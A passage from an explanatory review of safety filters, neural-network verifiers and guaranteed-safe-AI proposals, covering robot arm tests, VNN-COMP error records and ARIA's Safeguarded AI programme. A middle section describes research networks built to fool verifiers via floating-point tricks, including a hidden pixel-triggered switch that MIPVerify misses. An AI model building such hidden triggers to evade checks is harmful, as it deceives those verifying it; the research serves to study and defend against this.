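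The robot stood in front of two unpowered switches on a wall. The operator had to work one switch with a tool on the robot's right wrist, and the filter had to keep the tool at least 50 mm from the other switch and the walls. A program had fitted boxes around these objects using images from the robot's head camera. At each step, the filter let the tool close at most 35% of the remaining distance to the 50 mm limit. If the operator kept pushing against that limit, the arm returned to its starting pose and waited for permission to continue.

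In each of 12 rounds, the operator first tried to work the chosen switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Contacts with the wrong switch | 0 in 12 rounds |
| Successful operations of the right switch | 10 of 12 |
| Rounds with an automatic return | 11 of 12 |
| Smallest commanded gap | 50.00 mm |
| Smallest measured gap | 49.04 mm |
| Measured samples below 50 mm | 20 |
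| Failed solver calls | 0 of 180 |
| Control cycles longer than 20 ms | 461 |
| Longest freeze | 61.38 s |

Both failed operations came after the operator changed the target, and the operator attributed them to the arm's limited reach. The filter did intervene, altering 8% of the commands at one standing position and 27% at another, closer to the wall. However, 12 rounds without a contact are compatible with a contact rate of up to about 22%.

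The 20 samples below 50 mm are strictly violations, though by less than a millimetre. All of them occurred at the start of an automatic return, when the command had already stopped but the arm was still catching up. Liu and colleagues therefore consider tracking lag the likely cause. The gap is also calculated, as the distance between the arm's measured pose and the fitted boxes. The fit for the walls accepted points up to 9 mm from the plane, so the experiment cannot establish the tool's true clearance to the nearest millimetre.

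The lag was larger in two returns, where the commanded gap was still about 61 mm when the measured gap reached 50 mm. The filter reacted in time only because it checked the measured pose as well as the commanded one.

The difference can be larger when a learned policy sits between the filter and the motors. Morton and colleagues filtered the reference motion for a chop towards a table so that the reference stayed clear of the table. The policy overshot the reference and broke the constraint. A second filter on the policy's output fixed this.

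### Late cycles and a frozen arm

The switching robot's control loop was meant to run every 20 ms, but it took longer in 461 samples, up to 36.8 ms. The solver needed only 0.5 ms on average and never more than 2.5 ms. The computer also has to calculate the geometry and check the result, so a fast solver does not guarantee that the filter acts on time.

The design limited the harm from delays. The filter first checked whether the operator's command already met every constraint. If not, it tried to adapt the previous solution. If that failed, it sent the full problem to a background process while the arm held its position. Because the filter sent positions rather than velocities, a late cycle postponed the next small movement, whereas a velocity command would have kept the arm moving. With a joint turning at the limit of 1.5 radians per second, a hand half a metre away from it would move about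 28 mm in 36.8 ms.

When a filter plans more slowly than the controller acts, the controller may follow an outdated plan. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter for a four-legged robot that plans three times a second, while the walking policy acts 50 times a second. The policy takes about 16 actions per plan, and an obstacle may move before the next one. *Shield-Loco* counts violations in the plan separately from physical contacts, which helps to show whether the planner failed or its plan came too late.

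The 61-second freeze had a different cause. The tool had moved past the edge of the protected box, where the program's method for finding the direction between tool and box no longer worked. Without that direction, the program could not build any constraints, so it held the arm still. Because the arm did not move, the check failed again in each of the next 3,069 cycles, until the operator requested a manual return. In another round, the arm froze for 8.7 seconds because the filter rejected every step size it tried. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a freeze has no time limit and no automatic recovery.

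### Is it safe to stop?

The freeze did no damage because the switches were dead, nothing nearby was moving, and a separate balance controller kept the robot upright. Holding still is a reasonable fallback for many robot arms, but it fails if something is moving towards the arm, like the forklift approaching the robot in the aisle, or if the arm has pinned somebody against a table.

A walking humanoid cannot simply freeze, because during a step its centre of mass is often outside the area that its feet support. Suppose the centre of mass is 0.7 m above the ground and 5 cm beyond the edge of the foot. If the joints lock, the robot tips like an upside-down pendulum, and the offset grows to about 17 cm in half a second. To stop safely, the robot has to finish the step and reach a balanced stance, which takes time and clear floor space. Morton and colleagues list when and how to stop a humanoid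 as a separate safety question.

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because its wings need airflow. The closest it can come is to fly in a holding circle. At 70 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 870 metres, so this fallback is safe only while that much airspace is free and the fuel isn't running low. A quadrotor can hover, but it falls if its filter responds to an error by switching off the motors.

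Designers also have to verify the fallback. At one position considered for the G1, the arm's return pose was 49.2 mm from the protected box, so the safety manoeuvre would have ended in a forbidden state. Moving the robot back by 18.6 cm solved this but put the left switch out of reach. During the study, Liu and colleagues added a check that the return pose is at least 10 cm clear of the box. The return movement runs outside the filter, and the check does not cover its path.

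### Keeping a safe action available

The most thorough remedy is to build the motors' limits into the barrier function, as d − v²/10 does for the car. A filter based on a control invariant set computed under those limits needs no slack as long as the model is right, but the set is difficult to compute. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, Wabersich and colleagues found one in about a second by restricting it to a symmetric shape that computers handle efficiently, while a classical method had not finished after 24 hours.

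Training can also take the input limits into account. *V-OCBF* (2025) does this when it learns a barrier function from recorded data. Its filter still has a slack variable, which stayed close to zero in the experiments, but that does not prove it will be zero elsewhere.

Extra constraints can also keep a robot out of states where it has no safe action. Liu and colleagues had a simulated G1 press a guarded button with one finger. With rules that kept the finger centred and controlled its direction, the robot completed all nine runs safely. When they removed those rules, the solver found no solution for more than 900 cycles in each of two runs, and the arm froze. The finger had probably drifted to a place where the remaining constraints conflicted.

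A verified backup controller works even without a barrier function. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that permits an action only if it can find a sequence of further inputs that ends in a safe stop. The filter stores that sequence and carries it out if it can't find one for the next proposed action. As with shields, this keeps a safe action available at every step, provided that the filter finds a sequence at the first step, the model is accurate and the sequence is long enough to bring the vehicle to rest. Stopping from 10 m/s with braking of 1.5 m/s² takes 6.7 seconds.

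Park and colleagues tested this on simulated junctions where a learned controller drove every vehicle. Without the filter, vehicles collided in 4 of 100 cases with three vehicles, 12 of 100 with four and 15 of 100 with five. With the filter there were no collisions, although it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it. Stopping was a safe fallback here because no outside vehicle could hit a stopped one.

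A filter needs extra margin to cover lag. If a tool approaches at 0.2 m/s and follows its command with a delay of 50 ms, the real gap is 10 mm smaller than the commanded gap. A filter that checks only the command must therefore keep the commanded gap above 60 mm to guarantee a real gap of 50 mm. On the G1, the largest difference reported at a return was about 11 mm, so a margin based on the 0.96 mm violation alone would have been too small.

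## Can rounding errors or software bugs defeat a proof?

Rounding errors and bugs, in the verifier or in the controller's own code, can defeat a proof even when the model is accurate, the sensors work and the filter always finds a safe action in time. Researchers have exploited rounding to make verifiers approve unsafe networks, and bugs have produced incorrect results in the main competition for these tools. But nobody appears to have traced any of the controller violations described so far to either cause.

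### Why the same network can give different outputs

Neural networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal ones), and double precision keeps 53 (about sixteen). The difference shows in the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact answer to 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, and a computer working in double precision gets 1. In single precision, the addition should give 16,777,217, but the format can't represent odd numbers of that size, so the computer rounds to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0.

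The order of operations also matters. If the computer first calculates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ and then adds 1, it gets 1 in either format. Each neuron adds up many weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and a graphics processor that splits this sum among many cores may add the terms in a different order from an ordinary processor. Software libraries also offer several methods of calculating the same layer. Two machines can therefore run the same network on the same input and get slightly different outputs.

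Verifiers usually analyse the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but most use rounded numbers in their own calculations. A "safe" verdict can therefore be wrong because the verifier's calculation is slightly inaccurate, or because the deployed network behaves slightly differently from the exact one.

### Images that break a verified claim

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that exploit these differences. They targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning that with enough time it should either prove a property or find a counterexample. The networks classified handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The property was robustness, which means that changing each pixel by no more than a set amount must not change the classification.

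Jia and Rinard first dimmed an image until the verifier's result was about to change. For example, the verifier might certify the network as robust for the image at 0.6243218 of its original brightness, but not at 0.6243217. The brighter image is therefore certified with almost no margin. They then used the verifier to find the permitted variant of the brighter image on which the correct class had the smallest lead over its closest rival.

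Finally, they altered small patches of that variant at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept each change that reduced the lead. Changes this small affect the output mainly through rounding, which makes it jump erratically. Some of the jumps were large enough to change the classification.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two data sets, with five ways of calculating a network's convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out. Winograd convolution, which is faster than the other methods but rounds less accurately, accounted for the most cases, 32 of the 82.

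The attack depended on a verifier exact enough to place an image right at the limit. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that overestimates the range of a network's outputs. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed ones. The overestimation, which normally makes a verifier less useful, left a margin for rounding errors. The reachability tools that verify neural controllers also overestimate, so this particular attack would be harder to carry out on them.

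### Networks built to mislead a verifier

An attacker who can design the network has much more freedom. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built one around a neuron that calculates

ω − ω + 1

for some inputs, where ω is 2⁵⁴ or larger. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the correct result, 1. MIPVerify passes the problem to an optimization program, which rearranges the calculation in ways the user can't easily control. If it adds the 1 before the two large numbers cancel, rounding turns the result into 0. The verifier then concludes that the neuron never switches on, and it misses everything the neuron controls.

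Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of settings with three optimization programs, two commercial and one open-source, and every combination fooled all three. Weights as large as 2⁵⁴ are easy to spot, so the researchers also built versions that spread the multiplication over 20 layers, with an average weight of about 6.5, or 50 layers, with an average of about 2.1. At the smallest value of ω, between 92% and 99% of these networks fooled all three programs, and at larger values all of them did.

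They then used the neuron as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer by one, for example classifying a 3 as a 4. This pixel is black in every image of the data set, and the robustness test allowed changes of up to 0.1, so an attacker could trigger the switch in any image. The true error rate under attack was therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the switch.

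As a defence, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same, but the two large weights no longer cancelled exactly. The switch stops working in about half of the altered copies. In a copy where it still worked, the verifier detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible, and this defence may not stop them.

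Szász and colleagues proved in 2025 that a verifier can carefully track its own rounding and still not solve the problem, because correct bounds on the network in exact arithmetic do not necessarily hold for the deployed network. Slides by the automotive supplier Continental (2026) illustrate this with a verifier that calculates an interval for the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision, always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up.

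| Order of additions | Rounded result | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, so both intervals are correct for exact arithmetic. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the deployed network adds in the first, the network outputs 2⁵³, which lies outside the verifier's interval.

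Szász and colleagues used such sums to detect how a network is being run. The result of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ depends on whether the network uses single or double precision, and the result of the sum in the table can depend on whether it runs on an ordinary processor or a graphics processor. With these checks, they built networks that misled every verifier they tested. A controller built this way could behave well under the conditions the verifier analyses but badly on the robot's own chip.

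### How large is ordinary rounding error?

In all three studies, the researchers deliberately constructed the inputs or networks. Training is very unlikely to produce two weights of 2⁵⁴ that cancel exactly. The attacks matter most to anyone who must approve a network from a supplier they don't trust. For a controller that its own designers trained, what matters is the size of ordinary rounding errors relative to the safety margin.

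Storing a LiDAR reading of 5 metres in single precision introduces a rounding error of at most a quarter of a micrometre. In the smallest violation described so far, the humanoid's tool came 0.96 mm too close to a switch, which is about 4,000 times that error.

Rounding errors can build up inside a network, so suppose they shift the F1/10 racing car's steering angle by 0.001 degrees, about 2,000 times the error from storing an angle of 15 degrees in single precision. If the shift always went the same way and nothing corrected it, the car would drift about 5 mm sideways in seven seconds, while the specification required 300 mm of clearance. The actual drift would be smaller because the network receives a new scan ten times a second and can correct the car's course.

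Rounding matters more where a tiny difference changes a decision. The rule that Geng and colleagues verified steers fully left or fully right depending on which side of a threshold the car's estimated position falls. When the estimate is very close to the threshold, rounding can change which way the car turns. This is harmless if the proof covers both directions near the threshold.

Safety filters are similarly vulnerable when they choose an input exactly at the allowed limit. The optimization software may also accept a solution that breaks a constraint by a small tolerance, such as 0.000001. This has the same effect as slack of that size, so with γ(h) = h it can let h fall to −0.000001, or one micrometre below zero if h is a distance in metres. An experiment that counts every negative value of h as a violation would record one, though it would be too small to matter for a robot.

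### Incorrect results in the verifier competitions

Bugs are harder to bound than rounding errors, because a single mistake in a program can make its answer completely wrong. The best public record of such mistakes in neural network verifiers comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which each task is to determine whether a network meets a specification for a given set of inputs. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

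The organizers of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, usually don't know the right answers in advance. In 2021, tools did not have to supply counterexamples, and the organizers handled disagreements by voting or by looking for a single tool that differed from all the others. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) acknowledges that this tool may have been right. Under the current rules, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input. If the input does cause a violation, every "safe" verdict on that task is wrong.

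Competition scoring can penalize a tool for a correct answer. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) records a task where α,β-CROWN correctly reported a violation but was penalized because its team supplied the counterexample only after the competition.

The next table combines the counts in four reports: *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

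| Year | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| 2023 | NeuralSAT 35, NNV 35, α,β-CROWN 1 |
| 2024 | Marabou 403 |
| 2025 | SobolBox 55, NeuralSAT 5, CORA 2 |
| 2026 | Agate 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, CORA 1, α,β-CROWN 1 |

These figures include both wrong "safe" verdicts and cases where a tool reported a violation but supplied no valid counterexample. The second kind of mistake would not lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor performance partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

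In the 2026 results, one benchmark had 64 safe tasks and 8 violated ones. ACT proved all 64 safe, found one violation and received seven penalties. The penalties must be for the other seven violated tasks, where ACT either declared the network safe or gave an invalid counterexample.

Two of nnenum's penalties were on control-related benchmarks. One was for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The other was for cersyve, where verifiers check whether learned safety certificates for controllers meet their conditions in every state. If the cersyve error was a wrong "safe" verdict, an engineer relying on it would have accepted an invalid certificate.

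The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 3,164 correct results and one incorrect one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had 3,108 correct results and none incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. This is a strong result for software written largely by AI, but having no incorrect results in the competition does not prove that a verifier is sound.

SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, so it can miss a violation, and its developer calls its "safe" verdicts unsound. It still received credit for 204 such verdicts in 2026 and only two penalties in total. On one benchmark of image-generating networks, it got credit for nine "safe" verdicts, one more than any other tool. The organizers can catch a wrong "safe" verdict only if some tool finds a counterexample.

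### When hardware decides whether a verdict is correct

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. An input might violate the specification on the machine where a tool identified it, but not on the organizers' machine. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the threshold by up to 0.000001.

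| Tool | "Safe" verdicts counted as correct, no tolerance | With tolerance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 12 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 382 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 18 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 19 |

Each tool's count of incorrect results rose by the number in the last column. Excluding SobolBox, the change affected at most 2.5% of any tool's "safe" verdicts. So rounding can affect verdicts on networks not designed to exploit it, but only in a small share of cases and only when the output is extremely close to the threshold.

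The affected verdicts may still have been correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a network can meet the original specification but violate the slightly different one created by adding a tolerance. In 2026 they did not penalize tools for counterexamples that missed the output threshold by up to 0.0001, but they also did not use those counterexamples to overrule another tool's "safe" verdict. They acknowledge that this makes borderline decisions reproducible but can't determine which answer is right in exact arithmetic.

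### Tests with known answers

A direct way to test a verifier is to give it problems with known answers. One VNN-COMP benchmark, SAT ReLU, translates logic puzzles into small neural networks. Half of the 100 puzzles have a solution, which corresponds to a violation, and half do not. NeuralSAT solved all 100 in 2026, but it received 86 penalties on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. A test with known answers can miss bugs that appear only with other kinds of network or specification.

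Verifiers also tend to search for easy counterexamples before they attempt a proof. If this search finds a violation, the test does not check the part of the program that proves safety. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. The networks were trained to give wrong answers at chosen inputs but correct answers at most others, so that standard searches would probably miss the errors. If a verifier declares a task with a hidden counterexample safe, it must be wrong, even if no other tool can find the violation.

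Such tests matter because few tools can solve the hardest problems. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 safe tasks, and both proved all 68. Their agreement is reassuring, but the tools are not fully independent. Vibecheck uses some techniques from α,β-CROWN, and both can use the same commercial optimization program, Gurobi, so a bug in a shared component could cause errors in both.

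### Bugs where verified code meets other code

Several of the competition's errors came from code outside the verifiers' mathematical core. A verifier that misreads a specification, for example, can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. All of NeuralSAT's penalties in 2023 arose because it misread the specifications of one benchmark. The specification file format had no precise definition at the time, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in subtle ways.

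Conventional software with machine-checked proofs has also had bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three such systems, each of which coordinates several computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were at the interface between verified and unverified code, where the proof relied on an assumption that the surrounding code did not meet.

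This is good evidence that proofs remove bugs from the parts they cover, and that engineers should concentrate their tests on the rest. A learned controller has many such interfaces. One program converts sensor data into the network's inputs, and another converts the network's outputs into motor commands. If the proof assumes distances in metres and the sensor's software supplies millimetres, a correct proof about the network offers no protection.

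### Why nobody may have noticed

The evidence that rounding errors and verifier bugs seldom cause violations is indirect. Krasowski and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues recorded no violations in their final simulated tests, where a serious bug in their filters would probably have caused some. The numerical errors that Krasowski and colleagues encountered also caused no violations in those tests. For most of the violations described so far, the researchers had another plausible explanation, such as LiDAR reflections or an arm that lagged behind its command.

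When a real robot comes a few millimetres too close to an obstacle, researchers have little reason to suspect the verifier, because model error and sensor noise are almost always present and can plausibly explain the violation. A wrong "safe" verdict may also have contributed, but the verifier's output looks the same as for a correct one.

Rounding errors are also difficult to reproduce. Investigators need the exact inputs, but a log that stores distances to the nearest millimetre discards the digits that matter. They also need the same processor, software version and order of additions. If they rerun the controller on another computer and the problem disappears, they may wrongly conclude that the cause was physical.

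The competitions can't fill this gap on their own. VNN-COMP mostly tests networks in isolation, and a wrong verdict in a competition doesn't cause a physical violation. Sasaki (2026) reports on a separate contest that covers neural controllers together with the systems they steer. To link a violation to a verifier bug, someone would have to test a verified controller, record a violation and then recheck the proof with an independent tool. Verifying a controller can take days or months of computing time, which makes the last step unattractive.

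### Bounding the rounding error

The standard protection against rounding errors is to account for them in the proof. With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding errors can only widen the interval. The developers of PyRAT, for example, say it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) noted that few or none of the tools submitted up to then did this.

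The proof by Szász and colleagues shows that the bounds must also cover every order in which the deployed network might add its terms. A textbook formula gives such a bound for a single sum. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (sum of the numbers' absolute values),

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision, this comes to 2. The interval then runs from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 and contains both rounded results from the earlier table.

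The same formula reveals the problem in the network that Zombori and colleagues built. It gives a possible error of about 8 for ω − ω + 1 with ω = 2⁵⁴, so the verifier can't determine whether the neuron's output is 0 or 1 and has to return "unknown" instead of "safe". The error is much smaller for an ordinary neuron. If it adds 21 LiDAR readings of up to 5 metres with weights of at most 1, the error in single precision is at most about 0.0001. Bounds like this widen from layer to layer, but they should have little effect on the verification of a small controller.

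According to Continental's slides, a follow-up project has built a verifier that accounts for the order of operations, and a publication is forthcoming. Jia and Rinard add that methods such as Winograd convolution change the calculation itself, not just the order of additions. They recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

An easier option is to prove a slightly stricter specification, such as a clearance of 0.31 metres when 0.30 is enough. Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor. The extra margin is still a sensible precaution for a small controller from a trusted source, since ordinary rounding errors are far smaller than a centimetre.

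### Networks that do not round unpredictably

Another solution is to make the deployed network's arithmetic exact. In a fixed-point network, all weights and signals are multiples of a fixed step, so the computer can store them as integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the sum fits in the available memory. Many products already run networks with 8-bit integers to save computing power.

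Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose all signals and weights are multiples of 1/256. Every product is then a multiple of 1/65,536, and so is every sum of products. If the hardware's error is less than half that step, or about 0.0000076, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

The designer must verify the network after converting it to this form. The conversion changes the outputs, often by far more than floating-point rounding would, so a proof about the original network does not apply to the converted one. Jia and Rinard also noted in 2020 that researchers had studied training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

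### Proofs that another program can check

Neither remedy protects against a bug in the verifier. To protect against that, the verifier has to produce evidence that a separate program can check. For an "unsafe" verdict, a counterexample is enough, since anyone can run the network on it. A "safe" verdict needs a proof certificate, which records the steps that rule out every violation.

For example, suppose two signals in a network satisfy x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2, and a violation would require x + y ≥ 6. The certificate specifies that the checker should add the first two inequalities, which gives x + y ≤ 5 and contradicts the violation condition. Many networks consist of neurons that are either off or pass their input on unchanged, so a verifier can split the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. The certificate then contains one such calculation for each case, and the checker also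 confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker does not have to decide which cases to consider or which inequalities to combine, so it can be a short program that uses exact fractions. A bug in the verifier's search might produce an invalid certificate, but the checker would accept a proof of a false statement only if it had a bug too. For large networks, certificates can be very long because there are so many cases.

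VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for "safe" verdicts. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both call this a longer-term goal. Until then, running a second verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first is a reasonable substitute if both can solve the problem.

A certificate would not have prevented NeuralSAT's errors in 2023 if the checker had used the same faulty code to read the specification. The 2026 competition introduced a new version of the file format with a formal grammar and ready-made programs to read it, which should make such misreadings rarer. A certificate also applies to the network as the checker represents it, usually with exact arithmetic. It covers the machine that runs the controller only if it includes bounds on that machine's rounding or the network uses fixed-point arithmetic.

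## What do these violations imply for guaranteed safe AI?

Some researchers want to secure advanced AI with the kind of theorem used to prove that a safety filter works. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that tests alone cannot show that a system meets them.

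The controller experiments are relevant because they already have the structure that the paper proposes, on a much smaller scale.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model predicts how each of the AI's outputs would affect the world. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

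One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates the structure of molecules to disease, and the specification rejects sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. For each order, the system has to verify that the risk of harmful use is below a fixed limit.

The guarantee must be quantitative. It can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not, or an estimate of that bound that is certain to become correct only as computing time approaches infinity. After any finite time, such an estimate could still be too low, so "guaranteed" covers claims of very different strength.

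The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to overestimate the range of possible effects. A conformant model of a quadrotor has to meet the same requirement, but the world model may also have to include people, companies and other software.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

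| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomized tests |
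| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by humans | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
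| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with a search for likely failures |
| 8 | | | Level 7 with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier at Level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee, but a high verifier level does not compensate for a gap in the world model. The verified racing-car networks had a proof at Level 9 and a specification at Level 3, and they still crashed in 23 of 70 runs in the hallway with reflective walls.

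The scale for world models may also overrate hand-built models. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such models to reach Level 4 or 5, and for self-driving cars they cite a 2020 paper by Ivanov and colleagues, who also ran the racing-car study. The model of that car used constants measured on the real vehicle, and nobody had proved it consistent with the laws of physics, so it falls short of Level 4 as the table defines it. Building a model by hand makes its assumptions easier to see, but an engineer can still leave out the reflections.

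### What the proposal concedes about model error

Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect perfect world models. They acknowledge that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time and that learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

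The main protection in guaranteed safe AI is to represent uncertainty within the model. The model assigns probabilities to competing hypotheses where data allow. If nobody can justify a probability, it contains a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must prove safety for each of them, much as a filter allows for every disturbance within a bound. During operation, a monitor would compare observations with the model, and a trustworthy backup system would take over if they disagreed. Developers could also approve an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

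A footnote in the paper gives a simple formula for the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, then it is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day for a year. To keep the probability of safety at 99%, ε must be no more than about 1 in 36 million. Confirming this by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about 109 million independent steps without a model error, and those steps would have to resemble the ones the agent takes later. The formula is correct, but it replaces the problem of a wrong model with that of finding a trustworthy ε, which engineers already face when they estimate error bounds from data.

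### Is proof the only path?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee human control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of people.

In this plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and AI then rewrites these as ordinary software with a proof of compliance. AI may write the software and the proofs, but not the program that checks the proofs. Computer chips, drones and laboratory machines would run only software with such a proof. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus would fail at several stages, because the AI would not design the virus, the chips would not run an uncertified program, and the DNA synthesizer would not make the sequence.

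Tegmark and Omohundro start their argument for "only" from Gödel's completeness theorem. According to this theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful and malicious AI may find that way.

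If no proof of safety exists for a finite machine, a violation is possible, because one could in principle prove a safe machine safe by checking every state. In practice, a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find. A more serious problem is that a proof does not make violations impossible, because its axioms are only as accurate as the designer's description of the machine.

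Tegmark and Omohundro list this gap among their open problems. They call for sensors with proven accuracy and for a way to bound the error whenever engineers approximate a physical device as a computation. The recorded violations suggest these problems are at least as hard as finding the proofs.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports numerical safety requirements, but not necessarily proofs. Drug regulators get their numbers mainly from clinical trials, because nobody can prove mathematically what side effects a drug will have.

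### What has become of the UK programme?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million. Dalrymple launched its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and will run until the end of 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

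The plan has since changed. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery.

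ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the reason for the second change. The physical demonstrations were meant to offer a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but dangerous AI had become openly available sooner than the plan assumed. The revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, which Ammann (2026) published as programme director in May, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

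The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. By December 2026 it was funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In June 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also carried a funding call for teams to do adversarial evaluation, in which experts attack a system to find its flaws.

ARIA does not attribute any of these changes to failed guarantees on physical systems. But the change of focus means the programme will produce less evidence about whether such guarantees can work outside a computer. The first round of physical projects is continuing to its scheduled end, and Ammann plans for the programme to return later to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices.

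### The sceptics' case

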